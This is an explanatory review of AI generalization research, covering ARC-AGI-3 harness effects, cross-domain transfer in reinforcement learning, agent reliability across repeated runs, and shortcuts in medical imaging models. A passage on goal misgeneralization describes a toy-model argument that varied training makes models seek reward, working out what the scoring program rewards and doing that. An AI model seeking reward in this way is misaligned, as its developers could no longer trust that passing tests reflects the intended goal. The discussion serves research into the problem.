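AI coding tools did the first pass of this analysis, and a person then checked the findings. The ordinary runs did not show GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the Foundation used a separate setup that encouraged the model to describe it. The examples describe well what went wrong in particular games, but they do not establish why.

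### What the harness had to do with it

One possible cause was the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. In the Foundation's standard harness, the model can carry forward only what it writes in its visible replies, so it loses any private reasoning behind a move that it doesn't write there.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* scored 7.78% in this setup in July 2026. That month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results from letting the model keep its private reasoning between moves and turning on *compaction*, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue working from it. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of the painting game, in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness.

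In the earlier recordings, a model that rediscovers the same rule or never finishes a plan may be bad at reasoning, but it may also have lost its reasoning from a few moves before. The newer model's improvement on the same game makes lost memory a plausible part of the explanation, but it can't confirm this for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

A harness can also help by supplying a strategy. Researchers at Duke University built one with three public games in mind, and the Foundation then tried it on others. With Claude Opus 4.6, it raised the score on one game from 0.0% to 97.1% but left another at 0.0%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against past moves and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99% on the public games this way, although the researchers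 reran games with low scores and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the private ones.

These custom harnesses include human ideas about how to approach the games, whereas keeping a model's own reasoning would be just as useful for writing software or planning a trip.

### GPT-6 Astra and later models

Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra largely solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores on 55 of the private games were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The table includes December results that Faisal reports. All figures are percentages, and a dash means the sources here give no score.

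| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March) | 0.20 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.78 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2 | – |

The improvement cannot all be due to the harness, since OpenAI's models went from 0.20% to 70.3% without the adapter. But the adapter had a large effect on Astra. It also made the runs cheaper at every reasoning setting, probably because the model did not have to work out the same things again.

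With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 17.5% at the low setting and 35.2% with reasoning turned off. It may have scored higher with reasoning off than at the low setting because, without private reasoning, it did more of its thinking in the visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

The Foundation prefers the standard harness for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and argues that a truly general AI should be able to manage with its own notes. For comparing models with people, though, the adapter seems fairer, because the human players did not forget their reasoning after every move, even though they had no notepad.

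Smaller systems improved as well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that ran an openly available model on a single graphics card without internet access. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition. Unlike Astra with its adapter, this agent was built for the competition, so its score is weaker evidence of how a general-purpose system would handle an unfamiliar task.

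### What the high scores can show

A language model can learn an unfamiliar game efficiently, contrary to what people might have concluded in March. In a run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. It kept notes in a compact shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the order of its next moves. This behavior is close to the opposite of the failures in the earlier recordings.

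The median person in that comparison is the median among those who completed the level, and many people did not. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the results for the 25 public games add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, while only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. The Foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people completed each one. Astra could therefore finish far more of the games than a typical player.

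It is harder to say whether Astra is a more efficient learner in Chollet's sense. The action count measures experience within a game but not experience from training. If Astra had practised on thousands of similar games, learning one more in few moves would be weaker evidence of efficient learning. The private games make direct memorization unlikely, but outsiders can't rule out practice on games in the same format. People also bring prior experience, often including years of video games, and nobody has a good way to compare it with a model's training.

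The results are also a reason to retest current models before applying PotARCin's findings to them. A player who reaches the last level of an ARC-AGI-3 game has had to reuse rules from earlier levels in new combinations, and Astra did this almost every time. But it did so in one continuous session, whereas PotARCin's models started afresh with each question. A newer model could build on a rule very well during a session and still give inconsistent answers about it in separate conversations.

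The Foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. Its main reservation is that the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every level has a definite end, and nothing happens while the model is thinking. An office worker or a household robot must deal with unclear goals, other people and situations that change on their own. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as discovering existing rules.

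## Experiments that train on one task and test on another

To isolate the effect of a particular kind of training, researchers train several copies of one model on different domains (broad kinds of task, such as mathematics or code) and then test every copy on every domain. Tests of a finished model, such as those with moved cameras or rewritten questions, cannot isolate this effect. Most recent studies use reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark.

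### The transfer matrix

The results fill a *transfer matrix*, a table with one row for each training domain and one column for each test domain. The entry in row i and column j is

Tᵢⱼ = accuracy on j after training on i − accuracy on j before training

Diagonal entries, where i = j, give the gain in the domain the copy trained on. The other entries measure transfer, and those below zero are negative transfer.

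In an invented example, a model starts with scores of 40% in mathematics, 30% in code and 50% in law. After training on mathematics, a copy scores 60%, 38% and 47%, which gives the top row. The other rows come from copies trained on code and on law.

| Trained on (invented figures) | Mathematics | Code | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +20 | +8 | −3 |
| Code | +6 | +25 | 0 |
| Law | +1 | −1 | +12 |

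Each row shows how much training in one domain helps in the others, and each column shows how easily performance in one domain improves. Performance in mathematics improves a little with training in other domains, but performance in law improves only with training in law.

To measure *forgetting*, researchers train a copy on domain i, train the same copy again on domain j, and then return to the test for i:

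Fᵢⱼ = accuracy on i after training on i and then j − accuracy on i after training on i alone

Suppose the copy that reached 60% in mathematics then trains on law, and its mathematics score falls to 52%. The forgetting entry is 52 − 60 = −8 points, even though law training added 1 point to the original model's mathematics score. The effects can differ because the original model had less mathematical skill to lose.

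### Training on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each copy of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 5,000 problems of one kind, then tested it on every kind. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles were of 36 other types. The table gives changes in percentage points.

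| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics scores rose by at least 18 points whatever the model trained on, while logic and puzzle scores rose mainly when it trained on data of the same kind. Small differences in the table mean little, because the four copies' mathematics scores already ranged from 36.4% to 41.8% at the first training step, although they had all started as the same model.

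In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in two larger Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other domains. They improved at logic, reading tables and simulation (working out what a program does without running it) mainly when trained on data from the same domain. The researchers suggest that pre-training had already covered mathematics, code and science well, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out abilities the models already had. This fits the results, but outsiders can't check it because Alibaba has not published Qwen's pre-training data.

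Training on other domains also raised scores more on easy mathematics and coding tests than on hard ones. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained only on harder mathematics problems instead of a full range, it scored 5.9 points higher on the AIME competition but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

The order of training can also make a large difference. In the experiments by Yang, Wang and colleagues, a copy of the model trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Further training on mathematics cut that to 25.4%, a forgetting entry of −12.9 points. A copy trained on mathematics first and then science scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, slightly better in each subject than a copy trained on that subject alone.

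### Better reasoning or better answers

A score can rise because a model has learned to reason better, or because it has learned to finish its answer and put it where the marking program checks for it. The science column above gives scores on GPQA, which has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. All four copies started between 8% and 11%, which suggests that they often gave no usable answer. Mathematics training raised the science score to 19.6%, still worse than guessing, so the 9-point gain is poor evidence that scientific reasoning improved.

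The same doubt applies to some surprisingly broad gains reported in *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a library of more than 100 programs that generate and mark problems. Training Qwen2.5-3B on algorithmic tasks, such as search and optimization, raised its algebra score by 29.1 points and its geometry score by 22.3. All three kinds of task involve following a procedure, so a shared skill is plausible. But training on games also raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, even though the model remained poor at games. The training rewarded correct formatting as well as correct answers, and better formatting could help in every domain.

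The results also depended on the model. After training on the library's mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B gained 9.7 points on MATH, a separate set of competition problems, but Meta's Llama-3.2-3B gained only 1.1.

Negative transfer can have equally mundane causes. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's average score on two coding tests fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. After training on the same data, a version that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions fell only from 72.9% to 70.5%. When the researchers trained both versions on code instead, the one without that fine-tuning did worse on most other tests, partly because the format of its answers made them hard to extract.

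A useful control would be a copy of the model trained on random rewards. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random or incorrect rewards improved mathematical performance, especially in Qwen models. If puzzle training improves this performance no more than random rewards do, the puzzles probably taught the model little about mathematics.

### One training set, two opposite results

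In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one model's score rose while the other's fell.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (ACPBench) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | +13.5 | −8.4 |
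| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Competitive programming (CodeContests) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| Use of software tools (ToolUse) | −8.2 | +9.3 |

Gemma had gone through instruction training and Qwen had not, so Qwen may have had more to gain from learning how to answer. Qwen's score on questions about a short passage rose from 11.8% to 53.6% after the mathematics training, which is hard to explain by better mathematical ability.

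Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer another explanation. A model can often approach a problem in several ways, for example by algebra or by trying every case, and reinforcement learning makes it use the methods that earned rewards in training more often. Performance then rises on new tasks that need those methods and falls on tasks that need methods training has made rare. Because two models favour different methods before this training, the same data can help one and hurt the other.

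They looked for this change in Qwen's answers to 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. Training reduced the average number of distinct methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that the original model had not used on that question. These methods may not have been new, since 16 attempts can easily miss a rare one. If the original model used a method 2% of the time, there would be a 72% chance that it appeared in none of the 16 attempts.

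Narrower habits can be a disadvantage when a model gets many attempts. On the 2024 AIME problems, training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 15.7% to 33.5%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. That drop amounts to only two of the 30 problems, although the same pattern appeared on several other tests.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

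A new environment can change an agent's available actions and the form of its feedback, as well as the subject matter. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on one of five text-based environments and tested them on all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA requires answering questions with a search engine, TextCraft involves making Minecraft items, ALFWorld consists of household chores, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. These are the changes in score for the 7-billion-parameter model.

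| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

Transfer was positive in 15 of the 20 cases but averaged only 3.4 points, compared with 41 points in the environment the agent trained on. In the transfer from SearchQA to WebShop, Xi and colleagues saw a skill that both tasks use. The original model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details and chose the right product.

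The large exception is training on BabyAI, which lowered the WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. Unlike the other environments, BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on it. That is plausible, but the 3-billion-parameter model had the same training and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. Repeating the training with several random seeds would help show whether the difference comes from model size or chance.

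Training on environments one after another caused little forgetting in most cases. For instance, an agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.32 on WebShop, down from 86.50.

### What makes a training environment useful

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study from two months earlier, found much worse transfer. It used Llama-3.1-8B and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. In the most complete set of experiments, all 12 transfer entries were negative. One reason may be that the model had already trained on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, because it could hardly do anything in SciWorld without them. Some of the losses are therefore closer to forgetting than to failed transfer.

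The losses still differed between training environments. The table gives the average change in the other three environments, along with how much text describes each situation and how many steps an attempt takes, two features that Liu and colleagues think matter. Failed attempts count as 50 steps.

| Trained on | Average change elsewhere (points) | Characters per situation | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
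| SciWorld | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Environments that were both wordy and long did the least damage. Realism seemed to matter less, since abstract Sokoban did less harm than ALFWorld's household chores. The researchers acknowledge that four environments are far too few to establish a general rule, so they also ran an experiment in which they added irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in about half of the training attempts.

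This reduced the average loss from WebShop training from 4.7 points to 0.3, a large benefit for such a simple change. The losses from Sokoban and ALFWorld training shrank by only about one point each. ALFWorld had the least text, so it should have benefited most if a lack of text were the main problem. The extra text may help mainly by teaching the agent to ignore irrelevant information.

### Transfer of skill and transfer of goal

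An agent can also keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong purpose. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

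During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same rewards, so the rewards could not determine which goal the agent learned. Learning the wrong one is called *goal misgeneralization*, and it resembles a shortcut in an image classifier. A low score alone doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has lost its skill. To find out, an observer has to watch what the agent does, or place the coin and the end of the level in different directions and record which one it reaches.

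In the 2022 experiments, the agent made the mistake less often when its training was more varied. Some training levels had the coin in other places, so running to the right no longer earned every reward.

But variety can also favour a goal that nobody intended. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, meaning that a model works out what the scoring program rewards and does that. This may be because reward-seeking can work in every environment, while a narrower trick works in only one. If 1,000 training updates are spread evenly over ten environments, the trick can earn rewards in only 100 updates, while reward-seeking can earn them in all 1,000. With 100 environments, the trick can earn rewards in only ten updates.

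Checking one's work is a strategy of this general kind, but so is seeking reward. In the toy model, even if reasoning about rewards is very unlikely at first, enough variety in training can make it dominant. A model that seeks reward would transfer its skills well and might do what its developers want in every test, as long as the tests reward the right thing. We can't learn from a toy model how common this is in practice, but measurements on real models could help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

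### The gap between simulation and reality

Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of attempts, so developers prefer to run them in simulation. The *gap between simulation and reality* is the loss of performance when a system trained in a simulation moves to the real task. The loss comes from a distribution shift that developers introduce when they leave out or misrepresent some part of the world.

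In November 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee used this idea in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* to explain why AI has advanced so unevenly. He starts with a robot that the company Figure trained to walk in simulation. The skill carried over to a real robot without adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn that way because the hammer moves in the robot's hand, while the floor stays still as it walks. A small error in the simulated friction can produce a grip that fails with a real hammer.

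Lee argues that code and mathematics are like walking. A programming language has exact rules, so a program that works in training will also work outside it. Developers can check mathematical proofs automatically with the language Lean. Most office work is more like hammering, because it involves clients, colleagues and a wider world that nobody knows how to simulate. Lee therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

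Some training experiments support part of this argument. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains they had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Training on mathematics often helped with code, and vice versa, but such training gave no overall benefit in a group of tests that included law, finance and medicine. Results varied widely. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the domains they had trained on, and the changes elsewhere ranged from −28 to +24 points.

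Hu and colleagues also trained a small model on 40,000 questions from fields other than mathematics and code. Its scores fell on the tests in law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. The training used written questions with definite answers, so it did not need to simulate a client or a courtroom. The researchers think the scores fell because such fields have little reasoning in common. If so, better simulations would remove only one of the obstacles.

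The most serious objection to Lee's argument is that training may not have to resemble the job. If a model learns to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes while writing software, it could use those skills in a law office without having trained in a simulated one, as people often do. Lee's argument depends on how far skills transfer, which is an empirical question.

The evidence for this objection is mixed. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Sokoban training did less damage than more realistic training, but it still lowered the SciWorld score from 18% to 13%. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is more encouraging, but those games follow exact rules, so Lee could reasonably count them as easy to simulate.

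Simulations may also improve. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulations built from real settings. If that works for handling objects, Lee's comparison with hammering will be much weaker. For now it is a research programme, and simulating a hammer well would still not provide a good simulation of a client.

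### Small models and frontier training

The main limit of these experiments is the models they use. Most have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, many belong to the Qwen family, and they were usually trained on a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of problems. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the largest training runs now span about a million environments and occupy more than 10,000 graphics processors for weeks. An agent trained only on BabyAI may come to depend on a list of valid actions, and training on a million environments would give it many chances to unlearn that habit.

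Broader training could therefore produce much better transfer than the small experiments suggest. It could also make transfer look better than it is, since a supposedly new task may closely resemble one of the million training tasks. Leading developers do not publish their training mixtures and rarely release model versions from just before reinforcement learning. Outsiders need both to reliably measure even one entry of a frontier model's transfer matrix.

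## Repeated runs of AI agents

An agent can complete a task once and fail it on the next attempt, even with the same model, instructions and tools. A benchmark that allows one attempt per task cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one whose failures vary from run to run.

Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of completing any task on any attempt, while agent B always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and never completes the other 20.

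| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Success at least once in five runs (pass@5) | 99.97% | 80% |
| Success in all five runs (pass^5) | 33% | 80% |

The figures for A are 1 − 0.2⁵ and 0.8⁵. A is more useful if someone can check each result and rerun the failures, because it will eventually complete almost every task. Without that check, B is safer, since its users can learn which 20 tasks not to give it.

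### A study of 15 models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of difference in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works in airline customer service, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

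Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then repeated the tasks under three kinds of change:

- **Paraphrases:** GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
- **Faults:** the software injected timeouts, server errors and similar failures into tool calls with a probability of 0.2.
- **Data formats:** a time might appear as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or a database field might have a new name.

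After each task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the records for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

### Consistency

*Outcome consistency* is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. Agent A's consistency is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, while agent B's is 1. With only five runs, A's measured score would average about 0.49, because some tasks would by chance look more consistent than they are.

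The first preprint calculated this score incorrectly. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, explains that the old formula gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes, so four successes in five counted the same as three in five. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75%, based on that formula, when they announced the preprint in *New Paper*. The corrected scores range from 55% to 87%.

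Rabanser and colleagues still describe outcome consistency as low, with little reliable improvement in newer models. The corrected table is a bit more encouraging, since the four most accurate agents, at 75% to 80%, also have the four highest consistency scores. But even a score of 0.85 means that roughly a sixth to a quarter of tasks had mixed outcomes. An agent can also score high by failing consistently. The least accurate agent completed only 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80, which was possible only because it failed most tasks every time.

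Agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The time and computation they used also varied, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer. One based on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only 36% in all ten. Random choice of words does not fully explain the variation between runs. When the researchers turned it off in the models that allow this, outcomes still differed. Two smaller agents became more consistent, and a third became less so.

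Clearer instructions helped more, raising the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three runs from 45% to 58%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote these instructions using the scoring program's criteria. Some of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from requests that could reasonably be read in several ways, only some of which earned credit.

### Paraphrases, faults and formats

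*Prompt robustness* is accuracy on the paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The 15 agents scored between 0.76 and 0.96, and their accuracy did not predict these scores well. The four most accurate agents scored 0.84 to 0.90, while one with about 50% accuracy had the highest score.

The newest models did slightly better than older ones, but several models still lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell less on τ-bench because an airline agent has few valid actions, whereas a slightly misread GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search.

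However, the paraphrases varied in difficulty. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A rewritten version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital. As with rewritten test questions, some of the measured effect may come from changes in difficulty.

Most agents scored close to 1 on the tests with faults and changed formats. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but struggle with rewording. However, the fault test was milder than it sounds, because in the paper's pseudocode the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. With faults injected into 20% of calls, the agent would encounter one in only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The researchers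 also acknowledge that their format changes cover only some of those an agent encounters in practice.

Other tool errors are harder to handle. A timeout may only require another try, but a failed search often requires a new plan. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. In about 80% of failures, the main problem was that the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 97%.

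### Confidence and safety

An agent has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it completes about 70% of the tasks for which it reports 70% confidence. It has good *discrimination* if it is more confident about its successes than its failures. An agent that completes 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for deciding which results to check.

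Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. The researchers measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. The most accurate agent in Princeton's table tied for the lowest discrimination score, 0.54.

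Recent models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund. Severe violations were rare, and the researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide them.

### Is reliability just capability?

An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can report full confidence every time without being overconfident. One could therefore argue that separate reliability measures are redundant and that developers should just make agents more capable.

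In their appendix, Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy. Current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder tasks. Below perfect accuracy, two agents can be equally accurate but fail in different ways, like A and B. In *New Paper*, Rabanser and colleagues accept that very high accuracy could make reliability a non-issue, but they put the threshold for unsupervised high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%.

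In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of aircraft emergency procedures, the models qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash each succeeded in about 59% of runs. But qwen3.7-max succeeded in all three runs on 51% of tasks, compared with 43% for gemini-3.5-flash. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference in consistency.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) supports the objection. Its agents had to find the root cause of system failures, and a stronger model helped mostly by making them more consistent. Replacing a weaker model with a stronger one raised the share of cases solved at least once in three attempts by only 2 to 7 percentage points, while the share solved in only some attempts fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

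In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran five OpenAI models on tasks that involved reproducing the results of scientific papers. The study shares several researchers with the Princeton one. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, although the sample was small. But the agents reported an average confidence of 32% while succeeding 93% of the time, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Higher accuracy seems to improve consistency more readily than it improves an agent's ability to recognize its mistakes.

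The claim that reliability has improved only slightly also depends on the scale. The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and in Princeton's table it ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. Robustness was at least 0.84 for every agent, so it had little room to rise. The distance from a perfect overall score shrinks from 0.31 to 0.13, a substantial improvement.

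Rabanser and colleagues point out that if the trend in their first results continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% reliability to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Newer models

In late November 2026, the dashboard still covered the same 15 agents, the newest from May. Two other studies tested later models repeatedly. Li and colleagues ran each business task 20 times. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked short, easy questions in groups of four similar ones, and counted a group as reliable only if the model answered every question correctly on all four attempts.

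| Study | Model | Success on one attempt | Success on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (20 attempts) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues (20 attempts) | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Li and colleagues (20 attempts) | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Kelly and colleagues (16 attempts) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Kelly and colleagues (16 attempts) | Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
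| Kelly and colleagues (16 attempts) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of completing each business task, like agent A but with a lower success rate, it would complete only about 0.03% of them in all 20 runs. It actually completed 47.5% of them in all 20 runs, so it is much closer to agent B. Qwen3.8-27B is more like agent A, since it completed 89% of tasks at least once but few of them every time.

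Better ways of running a model do not necessarily close this gap. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), one harness made a model more likely to succeed at least once in three attempts but did not improve its consistency. The best combination of model and harness, which used Claude Opus 5, succeeded on all three attempts 78.8% of the time.

The best model now shows almost no random variation on short questions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9% of individual questions correctly at least once in four attempts and 97.5% correctly all four times, so nearly all its errors were on questions it got wrong every time. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's share of reliable groups from 63% to 81%. These scores probably understate reliability on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed.

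These models answered single questions without tools, but an agent has many more chances to go wrong. The hotel and travel tasks in the business benchmark take about nine actions each. An agent that got each action right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a nine-action task 91% of the time, but would succeed in all 20 runs only 16% of the time.

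## Studies of systems in use

Records from hospitals, roads and offices show how AI systems perform under changes that no researcher designed. A new hospital, for example, has different patients and equipment, and mistakes there can harm people. But researchers rarely have a control group or access to the system's training data. Incident reports also tend to leave out the cases that went well, so researchers can't calculate a failure rate from them alone.

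### Rulers and skin cancer

One of the best-known examples of a shortcut comes from a network that Stanford researchers trained to recognize skin cancer in photos. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) reported in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* that the network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appeared more often beside cancers in the training photos.

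This was an observation about a research model, not a controlled test of a product in clinics. Marks on the skin have caused a similar problem, though. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when they had markings next to them. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared, fell significantly.

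### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested the networks on new X-rays from those hospitals and from a third system in Indiana. The study used 158,323 X-rays in total.

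The results below are AUCs. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Trained on | New X-rays from the same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The largest drop is in the bottom row, but the 0.931 there was misleading. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one gives an AUC of 0.861 without using any information about the lungs. A network could easily do this, since a separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of these X-rays.

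The trick does not help within a single hospital. The jointly trained network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so it did no worse in Indiana, where it scored 0.815. The 0.931 was probably an overestimate of how well it detected pneumonia from the start.

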